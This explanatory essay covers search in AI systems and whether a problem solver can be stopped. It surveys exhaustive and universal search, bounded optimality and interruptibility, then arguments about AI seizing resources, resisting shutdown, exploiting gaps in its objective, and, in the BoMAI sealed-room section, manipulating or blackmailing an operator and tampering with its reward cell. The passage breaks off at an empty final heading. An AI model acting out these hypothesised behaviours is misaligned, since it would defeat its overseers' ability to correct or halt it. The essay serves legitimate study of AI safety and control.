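# Bounded and Unbounded Search in Intelligent Machines, and Whether a Problem Solver Can Be Stopped

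## What it means for a machine to search, and what can limit it

Search, one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence, means generating candidate solutions to a problem and testing each one against a stated criterion. Chess programs search through moves, theorem provers through proofs and route planners through roads. A language model given a hard programming task may write several versions of the code and run a set of checks on each.

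Because the test alone decides which candidate wins, a search can find a solution that nobody had thought of. It can also find one that works by doing harm, if the test does not measure that harm, and a machine running such a search may be hard to halt. Some researchers hold that unrestricted search is dangerous by default, while others reply that useful machines work within bounds and that the unrestricted searcher is mostly theoretical. Proposals for reducing the danger include making the search settle for less than the best solution, building machines that halt or do not resist being halted, and admitting only solutions that every affected party accepts. All of these positions rely on fairly old computer science about what search can achieve and what resources it requires.

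### Trying everything

Marvin Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gave the classic statement of the power of exhaustive search and the time it can take. Minsky called a problem well defined if it comes with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. In one sense, he wrote, all such problems are trivial, because if a solution exists, a machine that blindly tries every possibility will eventually find it. Programming a machine to do this is usually not difficult.

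Trying every combination on a bicycle lock is a simple search. Four dials with ten digits each make 10,000 settings, and a tug on the shackle tests each one. At two seconds a setting, a thief who knows nothing about locks needs at most about five and a half hours. With twelve dials, the same method takes up to about 63,000 years. Each added dial multiplies the work by ten, and most interesting problems grow this way.

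Minsky estimated that a full search of checkers involves some 10<sup>40</sup> move choices, and a full search of chess some 10<sup>120</sup>. He added that even a parallel computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search chess. The chess figure comes from Claude Shannon, and Hsu (2025) retraces his calculation in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black allow about 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though the division actually gives roughly 10<sup>106</sup>. Hsu estimates that modern hardware is about 10<sup>8</sup> times faster, which makes no practical difference.

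Minsky's observation covers only problems that come with a test. A computer can check a proof line by line, but it has no such test for whether a town is better off. When a test is missing, designers substitute a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want. The guarantee then applies only to the proxy, and a search that succeeds by the proxy may fail by any other standard.

### Heuristics

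Blind search is hopeless for most problems, so practical programs rely on heuristics. Minsky used the word for any method or trick that makes a problem-solving system more efficient, and he accepted that a good heuristic may sometimes fail, provided that performance improves overall. His main example is hill-climbing. The machine makes small changes to its current best candidate, moves in whichever direction raises the score fastest, and repeats until the score stops rising. This is attractive because the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of quantities the machine can adjust. However, the machine can stop on a local peak, a candidate better than all its neighbours but far from the best. Minsky thought the more common difficulty on hard problems was finding any significant peak at all, because most small changes don't affect the score and a few change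 it greatly. A heuristic therefore saves time by leaving most candidates untested. Which ones it leaves out depends on the structure of the problem and how the method works, and whoever designed the method may not have considered safety.

### Universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that searches through programs instead of solutions. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains it with the example of two algorithms that might solve a problem, when nobody knows which is faster. Running both side by side at half speed, and stopping when either produces the answer, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's universal search extends this trick to all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, a program that is *l* bits long receives a fraction 2<sup>−*l*</sup>,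 which gives short programs much more time than long ones. Most programs print nonsense or run forever, so the method must check every output and discard the failures.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out a schedule that an ordinary computer could follow. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Begin with a budget of *t* = 2 steps.
2. Take every program of up to log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits, shortest first, and run each for at most *t* × 2<sup>−*l*</sup> steps.
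3. If some program produces a solution that passes the test, stop.
4. Otherwise double *t* and go back to step 2.

In the round with a budget of 1,024 steps, for instance, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program runs for one.

The cost follows in a few lines. The coding scheme ensures that no program is the beginning of another, and under that condition the shares add up to at most 1, so a round with budget *t* takes at most *t* steps. If the search succeeds in the round with budget *T*, all the rounds together have taken at most 2 + 4 + … + *T*, which is less than 2*T*. Let the successful program be *l* bits long and need *t*\* steps, including the check on its answer. It finishes when its allotment, *T* × 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, reaches *t*\*. Hence

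total time < 2*T* = 2<sup>*l*+1</sup> × *t*\*.

The equality assumes that the program finishes exactly when its allotment runs out. Because budgets grow by doubling, the true figure can be up to twice as large. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reports the slightly simpler factor 2<sup>*l*</sup>, which comes from running all the programs in parallel.

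Universal search is as fast as the best program for the job, apart from a factor that does not grow with the size of the problem. But for a program of 40 bits, about five characters of text, that factor is 2<sup>40</sup>, or roughly 1.1 trillion, so a job that the right program would finish in one second could take universal search about 35,000 years. Useful programs are far longer than 40 bits. Hutter's algorithm reduces the factor to 5, but adds a fixed amount of running time whose bounds he describes as tremendous.

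Universal search also halts only when it finds a solution that passes the test. If no solution exists, step 4 keeps doubling the budget forever, and an observer who has waited a year cannot tell whether a solution is a minute away or does not exist.

Experience can reduce the factor, so these results may matter in practice. Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, suggested in 1985 that a machine should store its old solutions and build new programs out of short references to them. Each bit saved this way halves the factor. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, apply the idea to language models that reason at length before they answer. They prove that training can speed up the search for a solution by at most a factor of 2<sup>*I*</sup>, where *I* is roughly the number of bits that the training data save in describing that solution.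 Saving twenty bits would reduce the 35,000 years to about twelve days.

Achille and Soatto also conclude that if nothing penalizes computing time, a model with access to the test can solve tasks by brute force without learning any transferable method. Their theory covers only tasks that have a reliable checker, such as code with unit tests or proofs with a proof checker, and they acknowledge that most real problems lack one. For the tasks it covers, they show why penalizing computing time changes how a machine solves a problem as well as how quickly.

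### Five places to set a bound

In a bounded search, somebody deliberately limits the search in advance, beyond the limits that finite memory and electricity place on every physical computer. A designer can do this in five places.

- Candidates: which solutions the machine can generate at all. A route planner that draws only on the roads in its map will never propose driving across a field.
- Computation: how many steps, seconds or processors the search may use.
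- Time horizon: how far into the future the test counts the consequences of a candidate.
- Permitted means: which actions, tools and resources the machine may use, both in carrying out a solution and in looking for one. A spending cap is a bound of this kind, and so is a lack of internet access.
- Target: how good a solution has to be before the search accepts it. A satisficer, for example, accepts the first candidate above a set threshold.

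Arguments about "bounded" machines often confuse limits on computation, candidates, means and time horizon. A limit on computation does not exclude harmful means, because a harmful plan may be among the first that the machine tries. Nor does it shorten the time horizon, since a machine could spend one second comparing effects a century away, or a week choosing the best action for the next minute. Limits on candidates and limits on means are more alike, since a ban on some action removes every candidate that relies on it. But a list of allowed candidates excludes any plan that the designer did not foresee, whereas a list of forbidden means excludes such a plan only if it happens to use one of them.

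Other designs combine more than one bound. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the plans a trusted source would propose, so it limits both where candidates come from and how strongly the search selects for a high score.

Computation has the most developed theory of the five. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian began by criticizing the standard ideal of rationality in economics and philosophy, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability). No such agent can exist outside trivial settings, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes meanwhile. Artificial intelligence researchers had in practice adopted a weaker ideal, a program that eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started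 thinking. Russell and Subramanian pointed out that a chess program could meet this standard and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move.

Russell and Subramanian instead propose bounded optimality, in which the designer optimises the program rather than each action. For a given machine, environment and measure of performance, a program is bounded-optimal if it performs at least as well as any other program the machine can run, counting the time it spends computing. Such a program exists for any finite machine, because the machine can run only finitely many programs, even though none of them may be able to find the perfect action. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate the results with an automated mail-sorting facility, where a slow decision can be as bad as a wrong one.

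A bounded-optimal program is the one that scores highest on a given measure of performance when run on the available hardware. This definition accounts for limited computing power, but it doesn't protect against a bad measure. If the measure ignores some harm, the bounded-optimal program will cause that harm if doing so raises its score. Restrictions on the program's target or the means it uses have to be added separately.

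### Termination and interruption

A search can either terminate by its own rule, as when the lock opens or the list of candidates runs out, or be interrupted by someone outside it. Minsky was aware of the difference. In a note on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea of "ultrastability", he complained that it seemed little more than "the property of a machine to search until something stops it".

Whether a search terminates depends partly on the kind of test. With a pass-or-fail test, the machine can stop at the first pass. Achille and Soatto observe that a machine maximising a score cannot tell when it has reached the maximum, or whether the gain from looking further will justify the effort. Unless it can test every candidate or prove that no higher score is possible, it needs a separate stopping rule. They show that if the machine can forecast the likely gains, the decision becomes what economists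 call a Pandora's box problem, in which each closed box has a known cost of opening and an uncertain prize. A box's threshold is the size of prize in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box would equal the cost of opening it. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of threshold and stop once the best prize found is at least as large as the threshold of every box still closed. The halting problem is a harder obstacle for programs in general, because no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever terminate.

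A different engineering question is what result the operator has after interrupting a search. An anytime algorithm produces a usable answer early and keeps improving it, so halting it only reduces the quality of the answer. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) recommends this design for domains where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. Contract algorithms, by contrast, must be given their running time at the start and may return nothing useful if halted early. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al.) shows how to build an interruptible system from them by running the algorithm repeatedly with a well-chosen series of time allowances and keeping the result of the last completed run.

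In that literature, "interruptible" means only that a search halted early still leaves a decent answer. The definition assumes that the operator can halt the machine at any time, which is in doubt if the machine's plans can affect its own off switch. Halting a search also doesn't stop a plan that is already under way outside the computer.

### A town short of water

In an invented example, a town facing a water shortage asks a machine for a plan. There are ten possible plans, A to J, and the machine scores each by how far it would relieve the shortage. The score is a proxy because it measures only water. Only plan J does serious harm. The table also shows how likely a human planner would be to propose each plan, and which of three affected parties would accept it.

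| Plan | Score | Chance that a human planner proposes it | Serious harm | Farmers accept | Householders accept | Factory accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.11 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 20 | 0.11 | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | 30 | 0.11 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 40 | 0.11 | no | no | yes | no |
| E | 50 | 0.11 | no | yes | no | no |
| F | 60 | 0.11 | no | yes | yes | yes |
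| G | 70 | 0.11 | no | no | yes | yes |
| H | 80 | 0.11 | no | yes | yes | no |
| I | 90 | 0.11 | no | no | no | yes |
| J | 100 | 0.01 | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose the machine is a maximiser, a system that picks the highest-scoring candidate it can find. With only ten plans, it can test them all. It picks J, which has the highest score of 100, on every run, whatever order it tests the plans in. It does not use the other columns. It would still pick J if the harm from J were ten times worse, if a human planner would propose J only once in a million cases, or if J scored only 91, one point more than plan I.

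## The case that unrestricted search leads to harmful means

The maximiser picks plan J in the search for water only because the example gives that plan the highest score. If plan J had scored 50, the maximiser would have picked the harmless plan I. The case against unrestricted search therefore needs a reason to expect harmful plans to score highest. Supporters have offered several such reasons since 1960, and critics have disputed most of them.

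### Wiener, Samuel and Minsky

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set out the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years, according to Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004). Wiener disagreed with the reassuring belief, held by many people, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and that its owners could therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed out that IBM's checkers programs learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them.

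Wiener's main argument was that a machine may finish its task long before people understand what it is doing, even if they can eventually understand any machine they build. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because he no longer senses his body's position, although his muscles work. An operator can have a working off switch and not know that he should use it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation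 of it".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best known of those checkers programs, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified.

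Samuel was right that the machines of his day had no will, but none of Wiener's examples depends on the machine having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its program specifies. Samuel also concedes more than he seems to have noticed in his remark about subsidiary intentions, because a programmer can specify the rule for deriving them without knowing what it will produce, just as Samuel could not have listed in advance the winning moves his program would make.

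Minsky, in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), was more concerned with the range of methods than with speed. He expected programmers to stop writing out procedures and instead describe what they wanted to programs that would work out the details, which is roughly how people now use coding assistants. He warned that the wider the range of methods people leave to these programs, the more they expose themselves to accidents. They may not discover that a program misinterpreted their goals until it is too late to turn back. Minsky believed that the goals themselves are ambiguous, even though people like to think they know what they want and merely can't express it, so clearer instructions would be of limited help.

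However, a wide range of methods does not by itself make a harmful choice more likely. If one candidate in ten is harmful, and harm is unrelated to score, the top-scoring candidate has a one in ten chance of being harmful whether the machine tests ten candidates or ten million. Minsky's warning therefore holds only if doing harm is linked to scoring well.

### Variables left out of the score

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, one of the two researchers behind bounded optimality, compared the risk of optimisation to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He wrote that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

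For example, a workshop has 10 units of power to divide between a machine's speed and a filter for its exhaust. The score counts only speed. The people nearby want both the goods and clean air. For simplicity, the value of a split to them is the units for speed multiplied by the units for the filter.

| Units for speed | Units for the filter | Score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
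| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A maximiser ends at the last row, where the filter gets nothing, because moving any unit from the filter to the machine raises the score. The score does not reward dirty air itself. Score and value both rise between the first row and the second, so an engineer who tested only a weak version of the search might conclude that the score was sound.

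Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this claim. In their model, the machine's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. They show that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective and score higher, so the state could not be final.

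This need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the minimum may be tolerable. Their guarantee of serious loss requires two more conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way. Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total to 20, when all four stand at 5. But the objective keeps rising past that point, and the total ends at about 14, less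 than the original 16.

Russell's claim has exceptions, as his word "often" allows. The filter loses its power only because it shares a supply with the machine, and it would keep running if it had a separate supply that the search could not touch. The result also depends on the objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is not immediately obvious. It is likely to hold when a system pushes some variable to an unusual value, but it might not when the variables need only reach plausible values. If the workshop's score required a speed of 6 and rewarded nothing beyond it, the search could stop there and leave 4 units for the filter. Even so, a modest-sounding goal such as keeping a quantity steady may be dangerous, as the article's title indicates, because it can reward removing anything that might disturb the quantity.

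The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore model people who can revise it, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. If the machine may waste resources, the only way to guarantee against loss is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing, people can secure steady gains by always including in the objective the attributes for which extra resources currently matter most. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to correct it in time, which is Wiener's point about speed in mathematical form.

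The danger also depends on how good the search is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that catastrophe requires competence, and compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. The first sends random commands to its joints, falls over and lies there. Similarly, a coding agent that took random actions on an energy grid's software would struggle even to get a change accepted. The second robot is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen function of its camera images, so it would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, probably with terrible results.

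Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. If the designers send this information as a message of *k* bits, such as a compressed set of human ratings, then *k* must be at least the mutual information between their true preferences and the agent's objective (how much each reveals about the other). Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

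The agent in this model knows its environment and finds the exact optimum of its objective, which no real machine does in a complex environment. The model also assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are worth much less than the present state of the world. This is plausible for a superintelligence able to rearrange almost anything, since most arrangements of matter would not support human life, but much less plausible for a program that chooses among delivery routes.

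### Subgoals that serve many goals

In the workshop, the machine already controls the power it takes from the filter. Another argument holds that capable machines would seek resources they do not yet control. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, begins with a robot built to play chess. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, the robot would try to break into other computers to copy itself and would try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals, because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The subgoals he lists include self-preservation, keeping one's present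 goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

A machine planning to relieve a water shortage or build a school would find that controlling the town's budget makes most plans easier. Such subgoals resemble Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", except that a search has found them. Neither machine needs greed or a will of its own to adopt this subgoal, which does harm because other people need the budget too. The same reasoning suggests that a machine might resist shutdown, since it can't relieve the shortage while it is off.

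In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and works out which choices rationality would then favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

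An agent with random desires can be biased towards keeping its options open. Suppose one outcome lies behind door A and three lie behind door B, and the agent ranks the four in random order. Its favourite is behind B three-quarters of the time, so it usually chooses B. If each door leads to two outcomes, the agent is equally likely to choose either door. Whether such an agent tends to seize resources therefore depends on whether seizing them opens more outcomes than it closes. Having money usually opens options, but fighting the owner for it can close many.

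Gallow's result is limited as a forecast, though, because designers don't choose goals at random. People build machines to do work that they value, and most such work takes energy, money and computing power. Machines with real goals may therefore seek these resources more than machines with random goals would. But for familiar kinds of work, there are well-known, legal ways to get them.

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2025), challenges an earlier step in the thesis, the assumption that resources promote many goals. This assumption needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Sharadin considers accounts based on raising the probability of the goal and accounts based on fit, and argues that both undermine the alarming conclusion. The probability accounts already raise a difficulty, because whether an action makes a goal more likely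 depends on the alternative it is compared with. Buying a warehouse full of steel gives a machine a better chance of making a hundred paperclips by noon than doing nothing, but a worse chance than buying a spool of wire and starting work.

A maximiser doesn't need a definition of promotion, since it only compares the expected scores of whole plans. But this reply makes the supporters' task harder, because they must now show that a plan that includes theft outscores every plan that doesn't. Resources can be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth taking. The supporters' claim is most plausible when the goal has no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because extra resources then keep raising the score.

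### Why a limited goal may not limit the search

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine could carry on indefinitely even if its goal had a limit. His example is a machine whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. Its evidence about its own output can always be mistaken, so a rational machine would never assign a probability of exactly zero to having made too few. Making more paperclips reduces that probability, so it would keep making them. A machine told to make exactly one million would have no reason to make extra, but it could keep counting them and build better instruments and more computers to check the count.

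Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a simpler form of the argument in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener and Minsky had also cited, in which an enchanted broom carries water until it floods the house. In Soares's version, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so no amount of water can earn more than 1. But the broom cannot be certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximises its expected score, which equals the probability that the cauldron is full. More effort can always raise that probability a little.

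If each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, for instance, the probability is 0.9 after one check, 0.99 after two and 0.999 after three. A fourth check adds only 0.0009. If effort carries no penalty, even that small gain is worth pursuing, and so is building a wall around the cauldron to keep people away.

The argument weakens if the machine's objective subtracts something for each check. If it subtracts 0.001, the third check is worth making because it adds 0.009, but the fourth adds less than it subtracts. Rounding could have a similar effect. A computer that stores the probability in the usual 64-bit format cannot distinguish 1 − 10<sup>−17</sup> from 1, so after seventeen checks it would calculate no gain from another. Nobody would want to rely on rounding for safety, but it shows that only an idealised machine would search endlessly.

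A penalty on effort does not discourage harmful methods that take no extra effort. If draining a neighbour's well takes the broom no more effort than using the tap, the penalty gives it no reason to prefer the tap. Soares distinguished two faults in the broom's instructions. They leave out things the apprentice cares about, such as a dry workshop, and they always leave something to gain from further effort. Correcting one fault does not correct the other.

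Both arguments also assume a machine that ranks all its available actions by expected score. A program that reads a water sensor once and exits if the reading is "full" doesn't rank its actions, so it will stop even if the sensor is unreliable. Bostrom and Soares show that limiting the goal doesn't guarantee a limited search, and that a designer who wants to limit the search has to build that limit separately.

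### Blocking harmful plans one at a time

If designers add a penalty to exclude the harmful plan that a search ranks highest, the new winner may well be the most similar plan that the penalty misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Soares led, called this the "nearest unblocked strategy". In the workshop, a rule that the filter must stay switched on could leave it running on a hundredth of a unit. If a rule required the filter's circuit to receive at least 3 units, the machine could draw its extra power from that circuit. Each rule removes some plans, but the score still rewards taking power from the filter.

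How serious this is depends on which other plans rank near the top. Among the town's ten plans, a single rule banning plan J is enough, because plan I then wins. Yudkowsky's worry applies to richer domains, where a harmful plan has too many variants for designers to list. If fifty harmful variants of J scored between 91 and 100, designers would have to ban all fifty before plan I could win. A penalty on the harm itself would exclude every variant at once, but it requires a way to measure the harm, and often the score omits the harm because designers have no way to measure it.

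The non-adversarial principle holds that developers should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it from succeeding. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies the principle to a machine that suddenly gains access to the Internet. A directed machine uses the connection well because it has the right goals and understands which actions have good outcomes. A limited machine leaves the connection alone because its programmers have not approved the Internet as something for it to think about. Opposing a machine means trying to prevent it from acting on bad goals, for example by disconnecting it from every network and putting its processors in a cage that blocks radio signals. The article accepts opposition only as a fallback and says designers should plan as if the machine will get Internet access "on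 some random Tuesday".

One reason to accept the principle is that a barrier fails if any candidate the search can generate gets through it. But the principle is a design rule, not a theorem, and ordinary engineering often gets good results from several imperfect barriers. It also can't sensibly forbid all searches for ways to do damage, because security teams routinely run them against their own systems. Arbital's wording allows for this, since it permits a search if people don't mind it succeeding, and a security team wants to find the holes. The rule is harder to apply to a search for something desirable, such as more water, in which harmful actions turn up only as means.

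Limiting a machine to approved domains reduces the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but it excludes unforeseen good plans along with the harmful ones. Marklund and colleagues point out that outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer could reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

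## The case for machines that work within fixed tasks, time and resources

Most software that people pay for has a fixed job. A translation program takes in a text, produces the same text in another language and stops. It has no use for resources beyond those the task requires. Some researchers argue that far more capable machines could work the same way, and that nobody needs to build one that searches the whole world for the best way to reach its goal.

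### AI services

Drexler (2019) made a book-length case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He started from the services companies were selling, such as translation, image recognition and internet search, whereas earlier studies of advanced AI had started from an idealised human decision-maker. He wrote that a typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

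A very good machine translator may need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler argued that this knowledge does not widen its task. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, any computation that does not improve the translation lowers its score, so harder optimisation keeps the system closer to its task. In the workshop, harder optimisation led the machine to take power from the filter. Both can be true because the workshop's machine controlled something other people needed and its score did not penalise taking it. Drexler's argument works best when a task affects little besides its output and the score penalises resource use. Even then, if developers measured quality by reader satisfaction, the system might learn to soften every harsh letter.

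A translation program can't design a bridge, so Drexler also had to explain where general ability would come from. He answered that developing a new service is itself a service. Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads an unusual kind of scan. One program interprets the request and prompts the hospital to clarify it. Others propose designs, train and test a scan reader, and monitor it once doctors are using it. Each of these jobs can have its own limits, and so can the finished scan reader. A large enough collection of such services could eventually take on any task people asked for, although no single program in it could. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services.

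He applied the same reasoning to the worry that a machine might rapidly improve itself. AI research consists of human tasks, so if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate AI research too, and progress will speed up without any program that rewrites itself. The scan reader does not contain the machinery that built it, so testers can examine a stable product before anyone relies on it.

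Drexler agreed that instrumental subgoals arise naturally in machines whose goals have indefinite scope and extend into the indefinite future. He argued that gathering resources or guarding against shutdown would only hinder a service with a small task and a deadline. But he expected that human organisations might well use such services to pursue power. He also accepted that people will want some systems that plan and act in the world. He claimed that self-modifying agents would become optional because services could supply whatever made such agents attractive, though nothing in his model prevents someone from building one.

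### Plans that never come up

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that competent agents do not evaluate every possible plan and pick the one that scores highest. Someone planning a holiday thinks of a few places, improves the most promising idea and books it, without considering the vast majority of possible holidays. The argument also covers agents with large tasks.

Turner thought this mattered because every method of evaluating plans makes mistakes. Among all possible plans, a few will look far better than they are, and an exhaustive search will find them. He compared two children, one who wants to work hard at school and one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. Only the second child gains from fooling her, and the cleverer he is, the more ways he will find to do it. Turner concluded that designers should not build a machine whose aim is to find plans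 that an evaluator rates highly.

In the water example, the machine is more likely to pick the harmful plan J if it considers more plans. A human planner would propose J once in a hundred times. If the machine draws three proposals at random from such planners and keeps the one with the highest score, it picks J about 3 per cent of the time. With a hundred proposals, it picks J about 63 per cent of the time.

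A critic can therefore accept Turner's description of people and still worry about machines, because computing power makes it easy to generate extra proposals. Training is also a kind of search. It tries out many behaviours and strengthens those that score well, so a machine that considers only three plans may have learned to generate J first. Turner's argument is reassuring only if developers can also control what training rewards.

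### A machine in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to prove that a short time horizon can remove a machine's incentive to seek power. A reinforcement learner is a machine that learns which actions bring the most reward. A very capable one would normally have an incentive to take control of whatever supplies its reward and to stop people from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues looked for a setting in which their own reinforcement learner, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), would gain nothing by doing so.

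BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the reward it expects in the current episode.

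Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI can expect a reward of 0.6 for honest work at each step. After four steps it has 2.4. If it then persuaded the operator to leave as part of a plan to take control of every power station in the world, its total would stay at 2.4 even if the plan succeeded. If it finished the work instead, it could expect a total of 6. The plan can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when the rewards for the episode can no longer change.

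But BoMAI has to learn these facts from experience, and its experience might fit two theories equally well. One is that its reward is the number the operator types, and the other is that its reward is the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer. The two numbers match as long as nobody tampers with the cell. If the second theory were true, though, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the cell.

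Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward has to model the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory than a theory that models only the room. Other things being equal, each extra memory cell multiplies a theory's initial probability by a constant below 1. If that constant is one half, ten extra cells divide the probability by about a thousand.

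Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually use only theories in which influencing the outside world brings no reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor chooses the actions for a whole episode when BoMAI expects to learn enough from the mentor's choices, which happens less and less often.

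These results depend on strong assumptions. The room must not leak information, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. Accurate theories that involve the outside world must take more memory than those that don't. The true theory of the world must be among those BoMAI considers, which makes the algorithm hopelessly slow because it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, though Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens.

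*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the work, discusses some evidence for the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues took agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated control tasks, and used the width of each agent's neural network as a rough measure of its memory. In the smallest environment, which had two state variables, the narrowest of these networks was 20 units wide. In two environments with 24 state variables, the narrowest were 400 and 1,600 units wide. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It is also indirect, because the assumption compares a room with the same room plus the world around it, while the leaderboard tasks are unrelated to each other.

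BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, whether or not its answers are right. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that people can safely correct by trial and error, because the machine has no ambitions outside the room. That seems too optimistic when a wrong answer is dangerous. If the operator leaves with a persuasive but faulty design for a dam, people may die even though the machine gains nothing from the error. The 2021 paper suggests two variants that aim at correct answers. In one, two machines in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores the machine's text by how well it helps the operator predict real events.

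Cohen and colleagues worry more about blackmail, since BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. They argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he left. This works if the operator recognises the threat and can tell which of his own actions would carry it out.

### Rewarding one step at a time

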